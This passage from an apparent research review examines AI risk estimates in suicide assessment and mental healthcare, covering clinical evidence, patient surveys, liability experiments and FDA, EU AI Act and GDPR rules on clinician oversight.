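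She would instead work out with him what makes it hard for him to stay safe, what makes the danger worse and what protects him. Practitioners call this a formulation. In NHS England's example, a man called Jamil has attempted suicide after his business failed. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels he is a burden, while his close relationship with his brother helps protect him. Unlike a list of contributions, a formulation concerns one person's life and concentrates on what he and the people around him can change. The patient and doctor then write a plan for the next crisis.

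NHS England gives two main reasons for abandoning prediction. Suicidal impulses can change within minutes, so a score may soon be out of date. Also, about 80 percent of people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been assessed as at low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England calls this the "low-risk paradox" and takes it as proof that prediction doesn't work. According to one bereaved relative, staff asked a man "three crude questions from a checklist" and rated him as low risk the day before he killed himself.

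Risk labels can be informative even if 80 percent of deaths occur among patients labelled low risk. Suppose 8 of 9,500 patients labelled low risk die, as do 2 of 500 labelled high risk. The low-risk group then accounts for 80 percent of the deaths, but the death rate is nearly five times as high in the high-risk group. Withholding care from everyone labelled low risk would still be dangerous, because most of the deaths would be among them.

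Studies that tested the older scales directly provide better evidence for the guidance. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk* summarises one in which most scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings of risk, and some did considerably worse. If asking patients about their risk works as well as using a scale, talking to them is the better choice.

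The main critics reply that newer models are different. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024), they point out that many older scales only sort people into groups, so two patients just either side of a cut-off may get different care despite having nearly the same risk. OxSATS gives a probability instead. When its developers tested it on patients whose records they had not used to build it, OxSATS ranked pairs of patients correctly about 77 percent of the time, and its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. But a hospital with few beds still has to decide what probability is high enough to act on, and the clinicians who tried OxSATS couldn't agree on one.

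Because suicide is rare, most of the people any model flags will not die by suicide. How much that matters depends on how clinicians respond to the flag. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an American analysis in which safety planning and follow-up calls could be cost-effective even if only 8 in 1,000 flagged patients went on to attempt suicide. An unnecessary phone call probably does little harm to the therapeutic relationship, but an unnecessary admission could do a great deal. NHS England notes that fear of hospital often stops people from disclosing suicidal feelings.

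Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, also criticise how NICE reached its recommendations. The evidence review included only two studies, both of which compared risk ratings by different kinds of staff. Neither tested what happens to patients when a hospital adopts a tool. The committee therefore relied mostly on its own experience, yet it made strong claims about harm and saw no need to recommend further research. NHS England then extended the advice to other patients without a new review. Fazel helped develop OxSATS and related models, which gives him an interest in the outcome, but the description of the two studies is easy to check and the criticism is fair.

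The critics' own evidence is mixed. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models, of which researchers had tested only 14 on new groups of patients. Five predicted well, but the reviewers rated every study that developed a model at high risk of bias. The review covered models published by November 2021, so it did not assess OxSATS.

Both sides of the dispute worry that hospitals will use low scores to refuse care, though Seyedsalehi and Fazel ask whether this happens more often with tools than without them, and nobody has measured that. Both sides also oppose using models before researchers have studied the effects on patients. The rule against refusing care because of a score seems sound, since a low chance of dying within a year doesn't mean a patient needs no help, but the case for hiding the estimate from doctors altogether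 is much weaker.

### When the patient asks why

If the man questions his 20 percent, a doctor using an opaque model can only tell him how accurate the model usually is, as in Bjerring and Busch's case of Mary. In *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* (2026), Ruan, Hu and colleagues go further and argue that a recommendation is not clinically valid unless a clinician can understand and defend it. In *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026), Morgado writes that unexplained suicide predictions fundamentally challenge the relationship between patient and clinician. Both articles are arguments and do not test how patients react.

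Developers and practitioners say they want explanations of AI results for similar reasons. *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (Guhan, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 interviews with people who build systems that infer mental states from faces, voices or phone data. Many thought explainable results would help clinicians convey the reasoning to patients. Alotaibi and Sas interviewed 18 British mental health practitioners for *There is a Place for it* (2026), and one wanted to see "some kind of pathway" from the symptoms to the recommendation.

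A list of the factors that contributed to a risk estimate may not give a patient the explanation he wants. If his doctor says that his age and a previous diagnosis raised his estimated risk, her description of the calculation is accurate, but he may hear that he is in a bad category and can't leave it. Clinicians can find such lists unsatisfying too. One Danish psychologist complained that a model's explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important".

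That psychologist took part in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, 2025), which studied a model for an online clinic treating depression and anxiety. The model combines patients' questionnaire answers into scores similar to those psychologists already use. It estimates which of four treatments fits best, and shows how uncertain the estimate is and the factors for and against each option. Five of the clinic's nine screening psychologists tried it on fictional patients.

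For one patient, whose questionnaire scores were all low, the model suggested treatment for a specific phobia. Its explanation showed that the patient had answered yes to having a phobia, which surprised several psychologists who had missed that answer. A real patient would probably feel better understood if the psychologist had noticed it.

All five also saw it as a serious limitation that the model did not use the free text patients had written about themselves, and one psychologist would not be comfortable without "the patient's own words". The same psychologist described how a patient might open up for an hour in an interview and then be turned away because of something he had already written in his application. The psychologists were mostly willing to let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but not to let it reject anyone.

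Kelly's study measured the psychologists' trust in the model, so it can't show whether patients would trust the psychologists more. It is also limited evidence about clinicians, because it included only five psychologists, they started out fairly positive about AI, and one of their main reasons for trusting the model was that it agreed with their own judgement.

Clinicians working without software can't always explain their judgements either. The ones Ouaret Sorr and Ryland interviewed relied largely on experience and pattern recognition, and varied considerably in how much weight they gave to protective factors. If a patient asks his doctor why she thinks he is in danger, she may answer warmly without describing how she reached her view. An interpretable model would at least let him see part of the reasoning and object to it, for example by pointing out that the second overdose on his record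 was someone else's.

### A third authority in the room

A family doctor interviewed by Weir and colleagues described an ideal in which the computer is "the third person in the room" and doctor and patient bring it into the conversation together. Other participants expected patients to defer too readily to advice backed by a computer, and a psychiatrist imagined a patient saying, "I agree with the machine and not you."

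The psychiatrist thought this would make for a good discussion, and sometimes it would. A doctor who explains why she disagrees with the software shows the patient that she is thinking about him in particular. Disagreeing with the software is harder when she wants to keep a patient in hospital and he wants to leave. If the screen shows a low risk, he can cite it against her, and she may seem to be ignoring the evidence. Showing how much each factor contributed to the score could help her explain that the model lacks a crucial fact. It could equally lead them to argue about the formula instead of discussing his safety.

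Clinicians often object more to AI's role in judgement than to AI itself. For *Algorithmic reconfiguration of mental health care*, Banfi and Crescentini (2026) interviewed 14 Italian psychologists, who found it acceptable to automate practical tasks but saw other uses as threats to clinical judgement. Similarly, Alotaibi and Sas's participants saw many uses for AI in gathering information and supporting treatment, but resisted diagnosis without a practitioner's oversight. One feared that it would dehumanise patients by labelling them "depressed, really high risk" and losing the nuances.

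That is an objection to automation and scoring, and making the model interpretable would not answer it. Some objections concern the clinician's standing more than the patient's care. A family doctor in Weir's study said a decision tool seemed to be "infringing on my years of training". The feeling is understandable, but a patient might not mind.

### What patients hold back

A patient who thinks software is recording and scoring his answers may be more careful about what he says. This matters especially in suicide risk assessments, where honesty is most important but admitting suicidal intent can lead to a hospital stay he doesn't want. Twelve of the 18 practitioners interviewed by Alotaibi and Sas worried about how AI systems would store and protect personal data, and one asked whether clients would be "fully truthful" in what they entered. Neither finding shows that patients disclose less.

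Transparency could make the problem worse. If the doctor shows the man that drug use raised his estimate, he learns what to leave out next time. He would find it harder to hide facts already in his record, and most patients presumably aren't trying to mislead their doctor. Still, a hospital that shows patients how each factor affected their estimates should check whether the patients' later answers change.

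Software may also help some people open up. Banfi and Crescentini cite earlier research in which users found generative AI less judgemental than professionals. Some practitioners in Alotaibi and Sas's study liked the idea of patients sharing digital diaries between sessions, and one said that a sudden deterioration "would give you something to talk to them about". One of them also thought that sharing a diary would make the client more accountable, which will feel supportive to some patients and like surveillance to others.

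### Time for conversation

The most common hope is that AI will do the paperwork and analysis while the clinician talks to the patient. A psychiatrist told Weir and colleagues that help identifying possible diagnoses might leave more time to build a relationship. Ruan and colleagues centre their proposal on this idea, with software preparing a short, explained summary beforehand so that the clinician can give the whole session to the patient.

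Whether patients get the time AI saves depends on who decides how to use it. Alotaibi and Sas's participants listed higher admission rates and shorter waiting times among the likely benefits of AI. Both are good, but a service that uses the saved time to see more patients can't also use it for longer appointments.

Checking and correcting a model takes time, so the features that give a clinician effective authority may use up some of the time that was supposed to help the relationship. If software saves a doctor eight minutes of reading, and she spends five checking how each input contributed to the result and correcting one of them, the patient gains three at most. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that checking the output could become a burden.

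Some clinicians also hope for fewer misunderstandings. Several who tried OxSATS expected that a shared estimate could help staff in different departments understand one another, so the man might have to explain himself fewer times. One psychiatrist in Weir's study pointed out that a chatbot avoids the feelings that therapist and patient project onto each other. This is less relevant here because it applies to software that provides therapy, and many therapists regard those feelings as useful material.

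### Testing the claim

A direct test of the central claim would compare therapeutic alliance, patient disclosure or treatment adherence with and without a model that clinicians can inspect or adjust. Such a study is hard to find, though some research comes close. *Causal Relationships Between the Use of AI, Therapeutic Alliance, and Job Engagement* looks at psychological practitioners' use of AI in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of being able to inspect or adjust a model.

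The PETRUSHKA project has developed a tool that predicts which antidepressants are likely to suit a patient, as *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* explains. The tool asks the patient and the clinician about their preferences, particularly about side effects, and produces a ranked list for them to discuss. This resembles the value-flexible AI that McDougall wants. The project's protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, describes a randomised trial testing whether patients whose clinicians use the tool keep to their treatment better than those who get usual care.

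Such a trial can show whether the whole package works. But better adherence could come from a better choice of drug, the discussion of preferences or the extra attention. To isolate the effect of adjusting the ranking, researchers would need another group that used the same tool with the preference settings switched off.

A trial of the relationship claim could divide clinicians into five groups, all but one of them using the same model so that accuracy would not differ:

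| Group | What the clinician works with | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No estimate | |
| Bare estimate | A percentage without reasons | |
| Visible contributions | The same percentage with its contributions | With the bare estimate, to test opacity; with conversation, to test scoring |
| Adjustable contributions | Contributions she can also change | With visible contributions, to test modification |
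| Software first | A recommendation, with contributions, that software reached by questioning the patient before she met him | With visible contributions, to test automation |

Researchers should randomise clinicians rather than individual patients, because a doctor who has learned how the model works can't forget it when the next patient is in a different group. Patients would rate the therapeutic alliance after the assessment and again some weeks later. An interviewer from outside the clinical team would explain that confidentiality ends if someone's life is in immediate danger, then ask patients what they had held back. Researchers would check clinic records to see who came back. The first such trial should probably involve a choice of treatment for depression, where a mistake is easier to correct than wrongly sending someone home after an overdose.

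The researchers would need about 400 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in alliance, if patients' ratings were independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to give similar ratings, which might double that number, making about 4,000 patients in all. If the correlation between alliance and outcome in psychotherapy were entirely causal, a difference of that size in alliance would change patients' health by only about 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting that change would take about 5,000 patients in each group, before allowing for similar ratings. A trial of practical size could therefore show whether the relationship suffers, but probably not whether patients' health suffers as a result.

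## What do patients want from the doctor and the AI?

Clinicians may underestimate how comfortable patients are with AI. In a Gallup survey published in November 2026, over half of American adults were comfortable with AI tools making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). Only 36 percent of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with such decisions (Yesil, 2026, *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*). Gallup questioned more than 5,000 adults and more than 1,000 primary care doctors, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *蓋洛普最新民調*).

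The gap of about 20 points is between patients' answers and clinicians' guesses about patients, so it doesn't show how comfortable the clinicians themselves were. Part of the gap may exist because the patients' figure applies to AI that a clinician can overrule, while clinicians who guessed low may have been picturing AI on its own. 葉 reports that patients' trust in AI fell sharply for tasks such as choosing drugs and reading scans when there was no doctor to check it. Nearly half said a doctor's involvement would make them much more comfortable, and it mattered more to them than privacy, security or cost.

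Other surveys from 2026 found less comfort with AI in healthcare. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 30 percent of 3,488 adults were comfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 60 percent were uncomfortable. Pasquini (2026) reports that 47 percent of respondents to the same Pew Research Center survey expected AI to make relationships between patients and doctors worse, and 10 percent expected it to make them better. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, report that only one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI.

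Gallup told respondents that the doctor could override the AI and Pew did not, which might explain why their figures differ. It doesn't readily explain why Handler and colleagues' figure is the lowest of the three, since that figure concerns doctors who use AI, and most people would take this to mean that the doctor is still in charge. Perhaps people need to be told explicitly that the doctor can overrule the AI. A pollster could test this by mentioning the override to only a random half of the same sample.

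Gallup's condition also guarantees less than patients may think. A doctor who clears a queue of approvals at the end of a shift still meets it, because a clinician who "can" review and override needs only formal authority. The survey shows that patients want somebody to have the power to stop the software, but not how they would feel about a doctor who has that power but no time to use it.

### Judging a doctor who uses AI

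Surveys ask people what they think of AI, whereas an experiment can show how AI changes their opinion of a doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions, which differed only in whether they mentioned AI and what the doctor used it for. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5. The figures in brackets show how far each average fell below the version without AI, in standard deviations:

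| AI use in the advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 (0.16) | 3.66 (0.26) | 3.80 (0.28) | 3.32 (0.28) |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 (0.22) | 3.62 (0.30) | 3.82 (0.22) | 3.16 (0.40) |
| Treatment | 3.58 (0.30) | 3.61 (0.32) | 3.72 (0.34) | 3.15 (0.41) |

Every drop in ratings was statistically significant, and willingness to make an appointment fell the most. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who read about AI in treatment was less willing to see the doctor than about 66 percent of those who read nothing about AI.

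Ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of AI use. A doctor who uses AI only for paperwork keeps all her authority over diagnosis, yet people still thought her less trustworthy and less empathetic. This suggests that some people react to the mention of AI however the doctor uses it, which complicates the claim that clinician authority protects the relationship. But the advertisements didn't say who would make the final decision, so the experiment can't show whether saying so would have helped.

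Reis and colleagues call the effects relatively small but point out that trust correlates with how patients rate their own outcomes, citing a meta-analysis by Birkhäuer and colleagues. If the overall correlation of .24 in that meta-analysis were entirely causal, the largest loss of trust in the experiment would worsen outcomes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Never making the appointment could harm a patient far more.

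An advertisement is also a strange way to learn that a doctor uses AI, because the reader has never met her and knows little else about her. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* describes focus groups in which people talked about doctors they already had. Most said that AI would not change their opinion of their doctor. Some would think more of a doctor who used it, because it would show that she was keeping up with her field. Those who had a long-standing relationship with their doctor based their trust on that experience, regardless of the tools.

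Both results could be right, because people may judge a doctor by her use of AI when they know little else about her, but not when they have seen her for ten years. A patient who arrives in an emergency department after an overdose usually sees a doctor he has never met, so he is more like the people who read the advertisement. But focus groups are small, participants speak in front of each other, and few people want to tell a researcher that they would trust their own doctor less for using AI.

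### After a missed diagnosis

People also judge how a doctor worked with AI when something has gone wrong. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two studies of this that Choi, Kim and colleagues published in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026. In the first, participants held the hospital more responsible for harm to a patient, and were more likely to consider legal action, when the case involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor.

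The second study compared three ways of dividing the work between doctor and AI. In the autonomous arrangement, AI did the main task and the doctor had a limited oversight role. In the sequential arrangement, the doctor reviewed or built on the AI's output. In the interactive arrangement, the doctor made an independent assessment and incorporated the AI's input. Participants held the hospital significantly less responsible, and were less likely to complain, when the arrangement was interactive. The university's account reports this benefit only for the interactive arrangement, although a doctor also reviews the output in the sequential one. The Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work, likewise distinguishes doctors who actively collaborate with AI from those who simply rely on it.

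These results fit the distinction between formal and effective authority. A doctor who signs off on the software's output has the formal right to reject it, but a patient has no reason to believe that she formed a view of her own. He learns from the interactive description that she did. If this explains the results, lay people care about more than who signs off on the decision, and a hospital that adds a signature to an automated process shouldn't expect them to be much more forgiving.

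The studies measured the hospital's share of responsibility, though, so participants may have blamed the hospital less because they blamed the doctor more. They also had no reason to doubt the description they were given of the arrangement. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process, but a hospital could get that benefit with a leaflet, which is much cheaper than giving doctors the time to work that way.

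Experiments with mock jurors also found that people give doctors credit for effort. Bernstein and colleagues asked people to judge a radiologist who used AI and missed a brain bleed. Participants considered the radiologist less liable after two reviews of the case than after one, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). Nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality, according to AJMC (2026).

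But people can be hard on a doctor who disagrees with AI and turns out to be wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Bernstein's team, in which more than 1,300 participants considered two hypothetical lawsuits over missed abnormalities. They judged the radiologist more culpable if AI had found what the radiologist missed. Mock jurors do not judge doctors more harshly for following AI advice that matches standard care, according to the research summary in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for a Romanian study.

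The public therefore wants doctors to be able to override AI, but may punish them for overrides that fail. Successful overrides are rarely noticed, because the patient is fine and no one sues. A doctor who understands this has a reason to agree with the software when she is unsure, which in practice reduces the authority that patients say they value.

Patients seem to see this danger themselves. In interviews reported in *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, patients described AI as a tool and thought the professional should check its results. One said that "responsibility remains with the one who is holding the knife in his hands". Another worried that a doctor might be tempted to follow the app and stop looking through everything himself, which describes automation bias.

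*Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,653 Germans that compared doctors advised by AI with doctors advised by a human colleague. Respondents tended to assign some of the moral responsibility to the AI. An AI system can't apologise, compensate anyone or lose its licence, so nobody will bear the responsibility that people assign to it.

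### Explanations, reasons or assurance

Most patients want to know when AI is involved. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that 72 percent of respondents said it was extremely or very important that a doctor tell them about using AI in their care. At least eight in ten wanted to be told about AI that analyses scans, diagnoses conditions or explains laboratory results, and a majority wanted to be told about administrative uses too.

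Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare*, based on a November 2025 poll of 1,000 adults, concerns AI that chooses treatments or diagnoses patients. Asking patients for permission is different from telling them about the AI, because permission has to come before the software runs. If a doctor reads the man's 20 percent estimate on her screen and then mentions it to him, she has been open with him, but he can no longer refuse to have it calculated, and she can't forget it.

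The public wants doctors to disclose their use of AI, but the advertisement experiment suggests that people think less of doctors who do. Doctors who don't disclose it avoid that harm to their reputation as long as nobody finds out. Reis and colleagues recommend that doctors explain why they use AI and how it benefits the patient. This advice is sensible, but they didn't test it.

It is less clear what patients want to hear after "I used AI". They might want an account of how the model works, the doctor's own reasons, or just assurance that someone has checked the result and will answer for it. The surveys most support the last of these. Oversight was the biggest source of reassurance in Gallup's results. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* also reports that both groups want robust governance of AI tools and limits that preserve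 human oversight. Wolters Kluwer sells information products to hospitals, so it has an interest in how people see the subject.

Many patients also doubt the institution using the AI. Malcom's *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm* describes a study in which 65.8 percent of adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7 percent had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool wouldn't harm them. People who trusted their health system more in general were more likely to expect it to protect them. Explaining one risk estimate is unlikely to reassure someone who doubts that the hospital tested the software at all.

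Explanations may still reduce patients' reluctance to rely on medical algorithms in a way that assurance can't. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises research that attributes part of this reluctance to people overestimating how well they understand a doctor's decisions, which makes the algorithm seem mysterious by comparison. Explaining the algorithm can help, but a poor explanation can reduce trust instead. Persuasive explanations can also mislead people. In Xu's experiment, they led lay readers to make more mistakes. A patient's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it has helped him judge the estimate.

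Researchers could separate these wishes by giving participants the same vignette but varying whether it includes how the model reached its estimate, the doctor's reasons, who is accountable, or some combination of these. If stating who is accountable worked as well alone as with the other two, the case for showing contributions would have to rest on how they help doctors.

### Patients who turn to AI

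Many people already consult AI without a doctor. One in four American adults, or more than 66 million people, have used it for health information or advice, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). More than half of recent users did so before or after seeing a doctor, and most still preferred a human provider for sensitive conversations.

Patients use AI partly because it is easier to access than a doctor. HealthExec's *More than 80% of clinicians have had to correct AI-supplied misinformation* reports that Americans wait an average of 31 days to see a doctor, and that 65 percent of patients in a survey for the booking service Zocdoc had consulted AI because it was faster and easier. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. For them, the realistic alternative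 to AI may be no assessment at all, so comparing AI with an attentive doctor doesn't address their situation.

Some patients also want to avoid being judged. One in five respondents to the Zocdoc survey had tried to hide their use of AI from their doctor, and most of those said they feared the doctor's judgement. The same fear may well make people hesitate to tell a doctor how much they drink.

AI can also sound kinder than doctors. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues compared replies from ChatGPT and from doctors to 195 medical questions on a public internet forum. Health professionals who didn't know who had written each reply rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5 percent of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers writing short answers to strangers, and the raters weren't the people who had asked the questions. Still, the result is evidence against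 the idea that patients would lose warmth if software handled more of the communication. It is compatible with the advertisement experiment, where the mention of AI made a doctor seem less empathetic, because people may like what AI writes but dislike knowing that AI wrote it.

Believing that they are dealing with AI can also change what patients reveal. In a second study described by Cambridge Judge Business School, Moritz Reis and colleagues asked participants to report symptoms in a fictional case that needed sorting by urgency. Participants gave poorer reports when they believed they were dealing with AI rather than a doctor. The effect was moderate, but tests of the software's accuracy would not detect it because they start with information already collected. Yeun Joon Kim, one of the researchers, suspects that people see their own illness as unique and doubt that AI can diagnose it,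 but he says nobody properly understands the bias.

The case was invented, so the participants had nothing embarrassing to hide. Someone with a real secret might tell a chatbot more than a doctor. The man in the emergency department might give software a shorter but franker account of his week than he would give a doctor.

### What people say and what they do

People's stated attitudes to AI are a poor guide to whether they use it. *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* (Lindell) reports an Ohio State University poll of 1,007 adults in which 42 percent were open to AI as part of their care in 2026, down from 52 percent in 2024. Yet 51 percent had used AI to help make an important health decision without consulting a professional, so at least 9 percent had done this without being open to AI in their care. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) also reports that 25 percent had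 used AI to compare treatments or help decide on one.

People can use chatbots for health questions and still be wary of AI in their hospital care without contradicting themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about her symptoms chooses what to tell it and can ignore the answer. When a hospital runs software on her record, she may not control what data it uses or how the hospital uses the result. People also use AI without fully trusting it. Gallup found that only 4 percent of users strongly trust the accuracy of its health information, and 11 percent of recent users said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Digital Health Insights reports that among AI users in a Pew survey, 48 percent found the tools convenient but only 18 percent considered them highly accurate.

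Few studies observe patients making real choices. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* cites research by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26 percent of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40 percent for one by a healthcare provider. Most preferred the human even when the risk of misdiagnosis was higher, but they were more willing to choose AI if a physician made the final treatment decision. That research predates today's chatbots, and many people have since become used to asking AI about their health.

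In a real consultation, patients also have less choice than a questionnaire implies. A person in pain at two in the morning may accept whichever arrangement gets him seen, whether or not he prefers it. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which AI can issue some prescriptions without a clinician's review. The pilot could provide better evidence of what patients prefer if they can see a doctor just as quickly and at the same price. Otherwise, uptake will mostly reflect how hard it is to get an appointment.

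## What do laws and professional rules require?

Most rules on AI-supported assessment let a clinician reject the output but differ in how much of the software's reasoning she must be able to see. In the United States, how much she can see also helps determine whether a federal agency checks the software before hospitals use it.

### The American test

American law treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device unless an exemption applies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and developers often need its permission before they can sell one. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. Under the statute, which the government publishes on govinfo, the software must meet four conditions:

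1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory testing devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer doesn't intend her to rely primarily on them.

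Under the fourth condition, two programs could make identical recommendations from identical records, yet only the one that lets doctors review the basis for them would be exempt. But the condition concerns what the developer intends, so a program can meet it even if busy doctors never look at the basis.

The FDA interprets the conditions in its January 2026 guidance, which the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists as final. The guidance isn't binding, and according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the agency issued it without seeking public comment. The current version, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the inputs, explaining in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and describing the patients whose data they used. It also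 recommends that the software alert the doctor to missing or unexpected values in the patient's record.

In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth condition partly because the doctor can't find out the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A list of each variable's contribution would probably fill that gap, but the guidance requires neither such a list nor an interpretable model. A developer could instead offer a post hoc explanation of an opaque model, and the guidance sets no test of whether the explanation matches the model's calculation.

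Here is how the conditions would probably apply to an additive score and to a model that reads X-rays:

| Software | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Additive score for risk over the next year, based on the patient's history, with contributions and supporting evidence shown | Exempt, or a device on which the FDA doesn't enforce its rules | The doctor can review the basis and has time to do so |
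| The same score with its inputs and key variables hidden | Regulated device | She can't review the basis |
| The same score for risk over the next 24 hours | Regulated device | She has too little time to review the basis |
| Opaque model that reads chest X-rays | Regulated device | It analyses an image |
| Interpretable model that reads chest X-rays | Regulated device | It analyses an image |

The first row is uncertain because a risk score gives one figure instead of a list of options. The FDA says a single specific output may fail the third condition, but it doesn't intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples of such software include a score for the risk of future cardiovascular events. A one-year self-harm score looks similar, but the doctor in the emergency department uses it to decide whether a man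 goes home tonight, and the FDA might consider that decision time-critical. The agency reasons that urgency leaves too little time to consider other information and so increases automation bias.

The last two rows show the limits of the incentive. Developers can avoid FDA review by showing the basis for their software's output if it reads patient records, but not if it reads images, however interpretable the model is. Hospitals can still buy opaque image models that the FDA has cleared, since regulating software as a device doesn't ban it.

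Exemption also means that no federal reviewer examines a model before its first use. An additive pneumonia model that subtracts 0.40 from the risk score for asthma could qualify, because the doctor can see the term and the evidence behind the model. The law leaves her to find the fault, although clinicians often miss software's errors and can't tell from one patient whether a model's weights are right.

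If someone else finds the fault, the statute lets the government withdraw the exemption from a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The government must first publish its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment, and consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the software's recommendations. This could protect only later patients, because someone must first recognise the danger.

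The FDA is still deciding how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper asks for comments and creates no new duties (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. Under this approach, a program that drafts a diagnosis for a doctor to check could face lighter requirements than one that orders treatment itself.

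### Europe's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals more directly with the clinician's power to disagree. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. She must also be able to choose not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it.

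Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This comes close to requiring effective authority. A hospital that gave a doctor an override button but no time to use it would struggle to show that it had supported her, though the Act doesn't specify how much time she needs.

The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does. A separate list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that classify emergency calls or prioritise emergency patients, so it would probably cover the Danish cardiac-arrest software.

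None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Medical devices are in the second group. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties don't apply directly, so the duties may also change before 2028.

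Article 86 gives patients, rather than clinicians, a right to an explanation. A patient can demand one if a hospital uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects him and he considers the effect harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but it doesn't have to list every input's contribution.

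This right applies only to systems in Annex III, so it covers less of medicine than it seems to. A patient whom software places at the back of an emergency queue could use it, but a patient whose tumour an AI device misses on a routine scan generally couldn't, even though that device is also high-risk.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The article is outside the postponed chapter and took effect in August 2026, but it depends on definitions inside that chapter. A patient who invoked it today would probably first have to argue about whether the hospital's software already counts as high-risk.

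### Decisions made solely by software

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. When software uses health data, exceptions generally require the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A patient who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

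A doctor's signature may not be enough to take a hospital's decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, following a December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated the probability that people would repay loans, while banks made the lending decisions. The court ruled that calculating the probability was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

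By the same reasoning, the 20 percent self-harm estimate could count as a decision if doctors nearly always discharged patients below a fixed threshold, because the estimate would then determine the outcome regardless of who signed the form. If the doctor talks to the man, considers his circumstances and sometimes departs from the estimate, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. The case concerned credit, though, so it is uncertain whether its reasoning applies to a clinical estimate.

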